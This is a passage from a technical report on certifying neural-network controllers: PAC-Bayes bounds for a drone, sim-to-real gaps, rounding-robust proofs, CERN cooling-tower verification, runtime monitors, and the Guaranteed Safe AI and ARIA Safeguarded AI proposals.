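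Set-trained controllers could be verified with sensor errors up to nine times as large as those for controllers trained by other methods. That figure reflects both greater robustness and tighter bounds, so it doesn't mean that the controllers tolerate nine times as much error. Controllers trained against particular attacks did well under those attacks, but their certified worst-case reward was no better than that of ordinary controllers.

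Wendl and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. No existing tool can compute the robot's reachable sets, so they tested it with random noise and a strong attack. In both tests, the set-trained robot's worst runs earned more reward than the ordinary robot's. The tests didn't use a verifier, so this result can't be explained by set training making controllers easier to verify.

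## A drone in unfamiliar obstacle courses: when the exact worst case is uninformative

Splitting, tighter relaxations and training on sets all bring a certified bound closer to the true worst case, but none of them helps if the true worst case is a crash no matter what the controller does.

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) flew a 75-gram drone between cylindrical obstacles in a netted area 7 m wide and 18 m long. The drone keeps a fixed speed of 2 m/s for five seconds and can turn at most 45° away from straight ahead, so it must advance at least 7 m. If a row of obstacles blocks the full width within those 7 m, every possible controller crashes.

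The loss is 1 if the drone hits something and 0 if it doesn't. If the operating set contains even one blocked course, the exact worst-case loss L* is 1 for every controller. A perfect verifier would therefore return 1 both for a controller that gets through every passable course and for one that flies straight into the first obstacle. The overshoot is zero, but the bound rules out nothing because the loss can never exceed 1.

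The same thing can happen with starting states. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, warn that a poorly chosen operating region may include situations in which no controller can meet the safety requirements. An engineer can either remove those situations from the region or bound something other than the worst case.

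### Leaving out the hopeless courses

She might claim safety only for courses whose obstacles stand at least 1.5 m apart. A proof would then cover every such course individually, including those nobody has flown. But someone would have to check the spacing before each flight, and the proof would not apply to a course with a single narrower gap, even if the course is easy.

Majumdar and colleagues object that real environments rarely satisfy such geometric conditions, and that it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a robot arm that has to grasp unfamiliar objects. Another option is to require that an emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping or circling, is always available. They note that this can make a robot extremely conservative, since it has to avoid any gap too small for the manoeuvre. The verdict can also depend on what is left out, as it did on the assumed pilot responses for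 VerticalCAS.

Curcio and colleagues find the operating set during training. They begin with a small ellipsoid of starting states shown to be safe using a simplified model, then train a neural controller, test it on random runs and enlarge the ellipsoid as the controller improves. The final region was 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

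That comparison mixes two kinds of guarantee. The mathematical certificate covers every state in its region, given the model. The larger region's certificate is statistical. With confidence 1 − δ, a random run violates the requirements with probability at most ε. Getting this certificate with ε and δ both equal to 1% takes 459 random runs in a row without a violation. The region may still contain states from which the controller always fails, as long as they are rare. If the engineer retrains and retests several times, each attempt gives a poor controller another chance to pass, so she has to divide δ among the attempts.

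### Bounding the average loss

Majumdar and colleagues bound the average loss over random courses rather than the worst-case loss. They use PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Their method assumes that courses come from some probability distribution. The engineer doesn't have to specify this distribution, but she needs N independent examples from it and must be able to simulate the drone on each.

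Training produces a probability distribution P over controllers instead of a single one, and the drone draws its controller from P. Before looking at any course, the engineer also fixes a *prior*, P₀, which is another distribution over the same controllers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training courses,

average loss on new courses ≤ average loss on training courses + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

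The square root is a penalty for choosing P after seeing the courses. With many candidates to choose from, one may do well on those courses by luck. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from the prior P₀. It is zero if training leaves P equal to the prior. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 100 controllers and P puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The second term grows as δ shrinks, but only slowly, so requiring higher confidence adds little to the penalty. The whole penalty falls as N grows.

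Blocked courses no longer make the result uninformative. If 1% of courses are blocked, they add at most 0.01 to the average. The calculation also uses only the outcomes of simulated runs, so it doesn't over-approximate the network or the plant.

### When the bound reaches 1

An average of losses between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. Whether the formula gives such a bound depends largely on the divergence. Suppose the drone collides on 8% of 1,000 training courses and δ is 0.01, which makes the confidence term 8.75.

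| Divergence from the prior | Penalty | Bound on the average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.710 | 0.790 |
| 2,000 | 1.002 | 1.082 (vacuous) |

The controllers in the last row may be as good as those in the first. Neural networks reach such divergences easily. If P and P₀ are normal distributions with the same width for each weight, moving a weight's mean by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence, so moving all the weights of a 4,000-weight network that far adds 2,000.

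Majumdar and colleagues report bounds from a tighter formula that never exceeds 1. It gives 0.126 in the first row and 0.92 in the last. The 0.92 bound guarantees that the drone gets through at least 8% of courses, which isn't strictly vacuous but would hardly support a decision to fly.

Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, using two simulated robots that have to pass through a narrow valley without colliding. The neural controllers had about 900 parameters, and the cost of a run lay between 0 and 1. With up to 128 training runs, the direct bound on the average cost was above 1, which they call "trivial and uninformative". They then used part of the data to choose a better prior and computed the bound from the rest. In theory, this does not change the final distribution over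 controllers, but the bound fell below 1 with as few as four training runs.

The measured average cost after 32 training runs was below 0.1, so the direct bound was more than ten times the measured cost. The improved certificates still have one gap, because the theorem applies to controllers drawn from an exactly computed distribution, while the experiments used an approximation of it. All the measured costs stayed below the bounds, however.

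In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) attribute earlier vacuous bounds for reinforcement learning to the length of the task. The amount of data those bounds required grew with the fourth power of the effective number of steps. For a task of about 100 steps, that is a factor of 100 million, while the factor for their own bound is 100. They obtained informative lower limits on the average reward of simulated running and walking robots. However, the method has to estimate how long the starting state affects the system, and an estimate that is too low can invalidate the certificate.

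### The drone's guarantee and its 20 flights

Majumdar and colleagues gave their drone 100 candidate steering rules. Each rule turns the drone away from nearby obstacles, with different weights for different directions. With an even prior over 100 rules, the divergence can't exceed 4.6, so the penalty had to be small. After training on 1,000 simulated courses, they could guarantee with 99% confidence that the drone avoids a collision on at least 88.6% of new courses on average. The formula implies that the collision rate on the training courses was about 7% and that the penalty added four or five percentage points.

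They then flew the real drone through courses it had not been trained on, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system located the obstacles and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

A success rate of 90% is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials test it only weakly. The 95% confidence interval for 18 successes in 20 trials is 68% to 99%. A drone that could complete only 80% of courses would still score 18 or more about one time in five. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the 95% lower limit would be 83.2% (*Physical AI*, 2026), below the guaranteed 88.6%. By the same calculation, confirming it would take 31 successes in a row. The guarantee also applies to courses drawn from the simulator's distribution, so the flights are mainly evidence about whether the simulated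 results carry over to the real drone.

Such small samples are normal in robotics. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies use about 20 to 40 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a research team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares a controller that lands safely 10 times out of 10 with one that does so 200 times out of 200. The 95% lower limits on their safe-landing rates are about 69% and 98%, respectively.

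Badithela and colleagues reduce the number of physical trials by running some tasks both in simulation and on the real robot. They use these paired runs to measure the simulator's bias, then correct for it in a much larger set of simulated runs. In their experiments on robot arms, the method needed 20–25% fewer physical trials to reach similar bounds. It doesn't reduce the number of trials if the simulator is too inaccurate.

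### How much the average bound overshoots

New simulations take little compute, so Majumdar and colleagues could measure the overshoot directly for a simulated ground robot with 50 candidate steering rules. The robot drives among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, and they estimated its true collision rate from 100,000 new courses.

| Training courses | Certified bound | Estimated true rate | Ratio |
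|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 1.2 |

The true rate hardly changes, so the bound improves almost entirely because the penalty shrinks. With a tolerance of 0.15, the bound would be inconclusive for 100 training courses and sufficient for 500.

As in the corridor example, a controller that collides less often can have a worse bound. With 100 training courses, a more flexible controller with ten adjustable parameters collided on 7.5% of new courses, compared with 8.7% for the 50 fixed rules. Its bound was worse, at 0.224 rather than 0.178, because training had moved it further from its prior.

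An engineer with plenty of courses may not need PAC-Bayes. If she tested the finished robot on 1,000 fresh courses and saw 88 collisions, she could use ordinary statistics to put an upper limit of about 0.11 on the collision rate at 99% confidence, slightly better than 0.121. PAC-Bayes is most useful when examples are scarce, because the same examples can be used for both training and certification.

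Training with the penalty can also improve the controller. Majumdar and colleagues used 2,000 objects to train a neural network to choose grasps for a simulated robot arm. The network trained with the penalty had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded with 82% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 78% for a network trained without it.

### What a good average can hide

The drone's bound allows collisions on up to 11.4% of courses. It would be equally valid for a drone that crashes occasionally on every course and for one that always crashes on one course in nine. If the engineer has to fly a particular course tomorrow, she can't use the bound to determine which kind of drone she has. The bound also averages over the controllers in P, so a single controller drawn from P may do worse than the bound. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues use a version of the theorem that covers a single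 drawn controller but adds a further chance that the bound fails.

The bound also doesn't account for severity. Brushing the net and hitting a bystander both count as a loss of 1, so the bound limits only their combined frequency. The engineer could define a separate loss for hitting people, but showing that such accidents are rare takes a lot of data. Even if the drone never hits anyone on 1,000 training courses and P equals the prior, the tighter formula gives a bound of 0.87%. To certify a rate below one in 10,000, she would need about 111,000 training courses on which the drone hits no one.

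The formula also assumes that new courses come from the same distribution as the training courses. Majumdar and colleagues tested the ground robot with obstacles that were larger on average than in training. With 5,000 training courses, the ordinary bound on the collision rate for the original obstacles was 7.0%. Even a policy trained on the larger obstacles collided on 7.9% of those courses, so the 7.0% bound would not have held for them.

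They therefore derived a second bound, which holds for every distribution within a stated divergence of the original. It came to 19.7%, while the policy trained against it collided on 8.2% of the courses with larger obstacles. Most of this gap would remain even with unlimited training courses. The bound would still be about 17%, because it has to allow for the most harmful shift within the limit. It also can't cover courses that could never have occurred in training, because the divergence is then infinite.

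Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, measure the shift by how far the disturbances have to move on average, so the new distribution may include values that never occurred before. Their penalty is this distance multiplied by the controller's sensitivity to disturbances, so training favors less sensitive controllers. In a simulated double integrator with shifted disturbances, the average loss exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at every training set size they tried. The new bound held, but they had chosen a shift within the permitted distance. In practice, the engineer has to justify that distance from knowledge of where the controller will operate.

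She could instead keep checking after deployment. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases to compute an upper bound on a system's average error over that period. When the bound rises above the tolerance, the system stops acting on its own and hands over to a fallback. They tested this on classifiers, where a person can supply the correct answer afterwards. With the drone, some of the evidence that conditions had changed would be real crashes.

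## Differences between the certified model and the running controller

The drone's statistical guarantee depends on how closely the simulator's courses match the real ones. A worst-case bound likewise is valid only for the system that the verifier analysed, made up of equations for the plant and a mathematical description of the network. But the engineer deploys a real vehicle with software that rounds numbers.

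A loose bound may look as if it already allows for such differences. In the corridor example, the certified bound U was 1.5 m and the true worst case L* was 0.6 m, an overshoot of 0.9 m. Suppose the pillars stand 2 m from the centreline, and the model leaves out worn tyres, which add e metres to the worst drift. The certificate alone proves only that the vehicle stays within 1.5 + e metres, so it is enough only if

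e ≤ T − U = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 m.

This vehicle could tolerate 1.4 m of extra drift, but the engineer can't rely on that margin because she doesn't know L*. Another vehicle with the same certificate might have a true worst case of 1.49 m.

| Drift added by worn tyres | What the certificate supports | Vehicle with L* = 0.6 m | Vehicle with L* = 1.49 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 1.9 m: proved safe | 1.0 m: safe | 1.89 m: safe |
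| 0.6 m | 2.1 m: inconclusive | 1.2 m: safe | 2.09 m: hits the pillar |
| 1.5 m | 3.0 m: inconclusive | 2.1 m: hits the pillar | 2.99 m: hits the pillar |

She therefore can't use the overshoot as a safety margin, although splitting could turn some of it into one. If splitting lowered U to 0.7 m, the certificate would leave room for 1.3 m of extra drift.

The 0.5 m limit applies to the amount the error adds to the loss, which can be much more than the error at any one step. If an unmodelled push moves the trolley 1 cm at every step, the controller that halves the remaining distance to the target each time keeps the resulting offset below 2 cm. Without correction, the same push would move the trolley 50 cm in 50 steps. The engineer therefore has to work out how the error carries through the closed loop, ideally by including it in the operating set.

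### Can measurements bound the model's error?

A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce at each time step. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this property as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from the model to the real system. Reachset conformance is the weakest of three such relations reviewed in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), and engineers can combine conformant models of a system's parts into a conformant model of the whole.

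Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real vehicle, so engineers check that the model's reachable set contains their measurements. The vehicle could still leave that set in a run they haven't recorded.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that measurements alone can't bound the difference between the model and the real system. If the model's prediction is exactly right at two measured positions 1 m apart, the error between them could still be any size unless something limits how it changes. A method that is always sound must then either decline to give a certificate or return a set that can be arbitrarily wide, and therefore vacuous. If the engineer knows from the physics that the error changes by at most 10 cm per metre, it can't exceed 5 cm at the midpoint. Measurements may contradict this assumption, but they can't confirm it between the measured positions.

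A detailed simulator can provide much more data than a real machine. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and such a simulator over the whole state space. They test the method on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. The guarantee covers the simulator, so the engineer still has to account for any difference between the simulator and the machine.

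In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), the bound on the gap between the simulation and the real system holds only with a stated probability. Each state variable has its own bound, and their chances of failure add up. If each of four bounds has a 2% chance of failure, all four are guaranteed to hold together with a probability of at least 92%. A worst-case proof that relies on them is therefore guaranteed only with that probability.

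### One pendulum, two verdicts

In one case from the 2026 verification competition, a difference in the model changed the verdict. A neural network controls a pendulum that starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving away from upright at up to 0.2 radians per second. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start.

The benchmark's controller issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which model each command as held until the next, proved the requirement in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. Immrax, which models the command as changing continuously, found a violation. The pendulum in its simulation starts from the corner of the starting set with the largest angle and speed, and is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

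Sasaki and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different feedback models. The proofs and the counterexample can all be correct, so tighter bounds would not resolve the disagreement.

A controller can do worse when it reacts continuously, as the trolley shows. Suppose it starts 1 m from its target and its speed in metres per second is half its distance in metres. If it holds each speed for one second, it is 0.5 m away after the first second. If it adjusts its speed continuously, it slows down as it approaches and is still 0.61 m away. Only the first version meets a requirement to be within 0.55 m by then.

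When the speed is 2.5 times the distance, the order is reversed, so neither model is a safe substitute for the other. The continuous version settles at the target, while the version that holds its speed overshoots to 1.5 m on the other side, then back past the target to 2.25 m, with each overshoot larger than the last.

An engineer whose hardware holds each command for 0.05 seconds can use the three proofs. If she later installs a faster processor that updates the command every millisecond, the closed loop will be much closer to the one that failed, and she will need a new proof even though she hasn't changed the network.

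### The network in the proof and the network that runs

The deployed network can also differ from the one in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found in *No Soundness in the Real World* that theoretically sound verifiers can fail to bound the outputs of deployed networks.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ordinary ways the certified model can come to differ from the running controller. Engineers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can miss part of the original program's behaviour. The deployed software may also prepare its inputs differently. The converted network often still runs normally, so the engineer gets no warning that her proof is about a different function from the one deployed.

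TorchLean addresses these differences by defining the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it. The proof does not cover the fast routines that run on graphics processors, so the engineer still has to trust them.

### Carrying a proof over to a chip

Another approach is to prove that the controller stays safe despite any error up to a stated size, and then build an implementation whose errors stay within that limit. This extends VerSAILLE, the control-envelope method that Teuber and colleagues applied to VerticalCAS in 2024.

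A simple robot shows how VerSAILLE works. It drives towards a wall p metres away and chooses a new velocity v every T seconds. The control envelope permits any v that satisfies

v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p.

The robot then can't reach the far side of the wall before its next choice. The same argument applies after each choice, so the robot never reaches it. To prove that a neural network is safe for unlimited time, VerSAILLE only has to show that the network's output obeys these two conditions for every p ≥ 0.

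The argument fails if the robot's velocity isn't exactly what the network specifies. Suppose the network specifies zero velocity 1 m from the wall, but rounding or the motor adds 1 mm/s. The robot creeps forward and reaches the wall after about 17 minutes. Stopping earlier would only delay the collision, and the envelope doesn't allow the robot to reverse.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, treat this problem as a game between two players, Demon and Angel. Demon tries to keep the robot safe by choosing commands that the envelope permits, while Angel tries to cause a collision by choosing errors up to a limit δ. The envelope is *robust* if Demon can always win. The robot's original envelope is not robust for any δ above zero, but an envelope that also permits reversing can be.

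The network must then play a winning strategy for Demon. For the robot, this means T(v + ε) ≤ p must hold for every error ε between −δ and δ, which ordinary network verifiers can still check.

In the paper's example, T is one second and the controller is equivalent to

v = 10p/(p + 10) − 0.5.

The team proved the controller safe for distances up to 100 m, with errors of up to 0.25 m in the measured distance and 0.25 m/s in the velocity. At the wall, for example, the correct command is −0.5 m/s. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.25 m, the command rises to −0.256 m/s. The largest velocity error then raises it to −0.006 m/s, so the robot still backs away, though barely.

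The next step is to choose number formats for the chip. In fixed-point arithmetic, the chip stores each number as an integer with an implied binary point. If it keeps ten binary digits after the point and drops the rest, each rounding changes a number by less than 0.001. The tool Daisy bounds the total error with interval arithmetic or a refinement of it, and searches for efficient formats that keep the bound below δ.

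With 32 bits for every number, the robot's controller had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054 m/s and took 68 clock cycles. Since the proof allows an error δ of 0.25 m/s, Daisy could cut the formats to at most 17 bits and the running time to 30 cycles. But δ has to cover errors in the motor as well as rounding, so if the engineer uses all of it for rounding, the proof no longer allows any error in the motor.

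### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert applied the method to two cruise controllers and to the two VerticalCAS networks that had passed the earlier analysis in exact arithmetic.

| Network | Proof in exact arithmetic | Proof with errors | Search for number formats | Running time on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 cycles |
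| Cruise control, three commands | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 cycles |
| "Do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 cycles |
| "Do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 cycles |

The first cruise controller needed a new envelope because the old one let the car reach positions where braking even slightly less than the maximum could cause a crash. An engineer who skipped the robustness check and went straight to verifying the network would have seen the proof fail without knowing whether the network or the envelope caused the failure.

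The other three networks choose from a short list of commands by comparing scores. A rounding error, however small, can change the choice where two scores are almost equal. The proof therefore shows that the controller remains safe even where rounding could make the chip choose a different command from the original network. It covers every implementation within the error limit, whereas Bak and Tran's safety proof covered only the quantised version of their networks.

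The method still relies on the envelope's equations for the car or aircraft, and on correct limits for sensor and motor errors. The robustness check can also be inconclusive, because a counterexample may start from a state that the system never reaches.

### Neural networks in CERN's cooling towers

The same issues arise in industrial process control. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for steering particle beams, aligning equipment in the Large Hadron Collider and regulating its cooling towers.

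The cooling towers have to keep their outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) analyses a preliminary network for this task, with four hidden layers of eight units each. The network takes three temperatures as input and chooses a fan speed and one of three operating modes. It imitates a model predictive controller that would need too much memory and computation for the plant's programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer.

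They compared four ways of checking the network:

| Method | What it checks | Time for the fan-speed rule |
|---|---|---|
| PLCverif | The PLC code itself | 41 min |
| Z3, a general logic solver | An encoding of the network | 17 min |
| nnenum, a neural network verifier | A manual translation, split into two networks | Could not express the rule |
| Exhaustive testing | Every input to one decimal place | Under 5 min for all properties |

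The rule requires the fan to run at 60% to 100% of full speed whenever the tower is in ventilation mode. The network broke this rule, and the team confirmed that the fault was real by replaying the counterexample in a simulator of the PLC.

Nnenum took less than a second on the properties it could handle, while the other tools took minutes or hours. But the team had to leave out the network's final layers to use it, and it used different number types from the PLC. They recommend checking the PLC code directly as long as that is feasible, and switching to a network verifier when it isn't, then replaying the verifier's counterexamples in a simulator.

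Exhaustive testing was practical because there were only 273,921 combinations of inputs. It amounts to a proof for temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree. A fourth input with 100 possible values would have raised the testing time from under five minutes to eight hours.

Checking the code directly becomes much harder for large networks. Fink and colleagues consider tools that do this unsuitable for deep networks or ones with many inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says earlier attempts had mixed results, and provides 912 test programs for measuring progress.

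The cooling-tower properties all concern the network's commands, and none bounds the water temperature. That would require a closed-loop analysis, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left for later work.

### What the safety standards ask for

*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) explains that IEC 61508, a general standard, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, recommend formal methods for conventional safety software. But according to Fink and colleagues, IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety systems. An engineer at a chemical plant could therefore have a tight, valid bound for a network and still find no provision in that standard for using the network as a safety measure.

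A few newer documents do address machine learning. Fink and colleagues name ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469, which recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. They also recommend a way of arriving at the property to verify:

1. A safety engineer works out the requirement from a risk analysis.
2. A control engineer turns it into a specification, such as a temperature range.
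3. A specialist in formal methods writes this as a precise property for a verification tool.

The three usually have to repeat these steps several times because they use different technical languages and easily misunderstand one another. In this report's terms, the process determines the loss, the operating set and the tolerance. Fink and colleagues don't mention a rule for how tight a bound must be, so a loose bound below the tolerance would satisfy such a specification.

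### Checking a certificate while the system runs

An engineer who can't verify a certificate over the whole operating set can instead check it near the system's current state while the system is running. This works for the conditions that VerSAILLE derives from an envelope, which were originally developed to monitor running controllers.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies the idea to barrier functions. The test case is a satellite that approaches another and updates its thrust every 0.1 seconds. At each update, a monitor computes a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time, using only the limits on its thrust. If this region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier function's conditions along the part of the certified region's edge inside it. If a condition fails, the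 monitor raises a warning, and a backup controller can take over.

For a barrier function with eight layers of 16 units, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per update on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

How far ahead it looks matters a great deal. The team also tested a barrier function with 16 layers that the conventional verifier had already shown to be faulty:

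| Time the monitor looks ahead | Runs with a warning, out of 323 |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 |
| 8 s | 31 |
| 12 s | 68 |
| 16 s | 124 |
| 20 s | 181 |

With the shortest setting, an engineer would have seen no warning in 98% of runs, although the certificate was wrong. Some warnings also aren't evidence of danger, because the enclosure contains states that the satellite would never have visited. The enclosure grows with the monitor's look-ahead time.

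The monitor predicts the satellite's motion with a model, so an error in the model can make it miss a danger. Its guarantee also requires every check to finish before the next update, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't rule out an occasional check that takes too long. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the backup controller may also have too little time to prevent a violation.

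## Proposals to require quantitative safety bounds for powerful AI

The certificates described so far cover controllers with one narrow task, such as docking a spacecraft. Some researchers want the developers of far more capable AI systems to provide comparable guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They consider testing insufficient because it can miss serious failures. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

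### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the terms used for the corridor vehicle, the world model supplies the plant and the operating set, the specification the loss and the tolerance, and the verifier the certified bound.

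The world model can represent uncertainty by assigning probabilities or by listing possibilities without probabilities. In the second case, the verifier has to cover every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the second approach for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.1% chance of hitting a pedestrian who waits, 0.5% if the pedestrian turns back and 2% if the pedestrian steps out. If 90% of pedestrians wait and the rest are split evenly between turning back and stepping out, the average is about 0.2%. An engineer who doesn't know those shares has to use the worst case, 2%. If the tolerance is 1%, the average meets it, but the worst case exceeds it and so doesn't settle whether the robot is safe enough. However, the average is accurate only if the shares are, and they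 may change once people get used to the robot.

The proposal also ranks verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 give an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time but may be too low after any finite time, so it isn't a certified bound. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI allows such estimates, although Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require level 8 or above.

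### What control engineers would recognise

Many of the proofs would use methods familiar to control engineers. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, lists barrier functions, contraction metrics, bound propagation and splitting among the techniques Dalrymple hoped to combine. It also lists *reach-avoid supermartingales*, the counterpart for random systems of the reach-while-avoid certificate used for the docking spacecraft.

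The safety half of such a certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.01, its average stays at or below 0.01, so the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

Suppose a cart is d metres from the edge of a loading dock. At each step it moves 1 m away from the edge with probability 2/3 and 1 m towards it with probability 1/3. The average of V = 0.5ᵈ then stays the same, because

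(2/3) × 0.5ᵈ⁺¹ + (1/3) × 0.5ᵈ⁻¹ = 0.5ᵈ.

From 10 m away, this V proves that the cart has at most a 0.1% chance of falling off, which is the true probability. The function V = 0.6ᵈ also gives a valid bound, since its average falls by about 4% per step, but the bound is looser, at 0.6%. If the tolerance is 1%, either function proves the cart safe enough.

The world model is the least familiar part of the proposal. A few equations describe a pendulum, but this world model has to include every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. The specification is also broader, because it may refer to harm to people rather than an angle or a distance. To make this much modelling and proving practical, Dalrymple and colleagues would have AI systems do most of it. Nobody would have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

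### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI controller run a physical system only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, and would also search for proofs. The models would themselves be adapted into controllers that are easy to verify. When the verifier could not approve the main controller, a backup controller with stronger guarantees and lower performance would take over.

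The plan's possible applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and allocating mobile network capacity. Its machine learning team was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller with a proven limit on the probability of harm. The controller also had to outperform controllers without a proven limit.

ARIA cancelled the machine learning work in late 2025, before it had chosen a team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into software tools for writing models and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish.

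Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity and treats physical systems as a later goal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme's change of direction is little evidence for or against the original plan, because ARIA stopped the machine learning work before anyone had tried to build the controller.

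### Who decides how much harm is tolerable?

Ammann defends loose bounds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that gives 50 degrees as an upper bound on a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and she argues that a safety guarantee needs a correct bound more than an exact prediction. As with the corridor vehicle, a loose bound is enough if it is below the tolerance.

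The argument takes the tolerance as given. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should ideally come from collective deliberation. The choice of tolerance can change the verdict. Suppose a certificate proves that an AI-controlled machine causes a fatal accident with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per year, while the true probability is 1 in a million. Suppose also that a regulator will tolerate an average of one such accident every ten years across all the machines in use.

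| Machines in use | Accidents per year allowed by the certificate | True average per year | Verdict from the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Proved safe enough |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Proved safe enough |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | Inconclusive |

With 10,000 machines, the true average is well within the regulator's limit, but the certificate is too loose to prove it. With a million machines, the true average exceeds the limit. An operator who owns one machine could truthfully call the certificate sufficient in both cases.

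Dalrymple and colleagues would express the tolerance as a *societal risk curve*, which limits the yearly frequency of accidents of each severity. This would account for the number of machines, but someone still has to choose the curve. In Ammann's plan, how the people affected could make such choices legitimately is an open research problem.

They would also have to agree on what counts as harm. One specification in Dalrymple's original plan limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If an electricity grid would black out without control, a controller that mismanages the grid and causes the same blackout could satisfy this specification. A stricter specification would compare the controller with human operators instead of with doing nothing.

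### Harms outside the world model

Ammann also applies the case for loose bounds to DNA synthesis. To prove that a sequence can't produce a virus that infects people, she suggests checking whether any protein it encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. This over-approximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies, even when the proof is valid.

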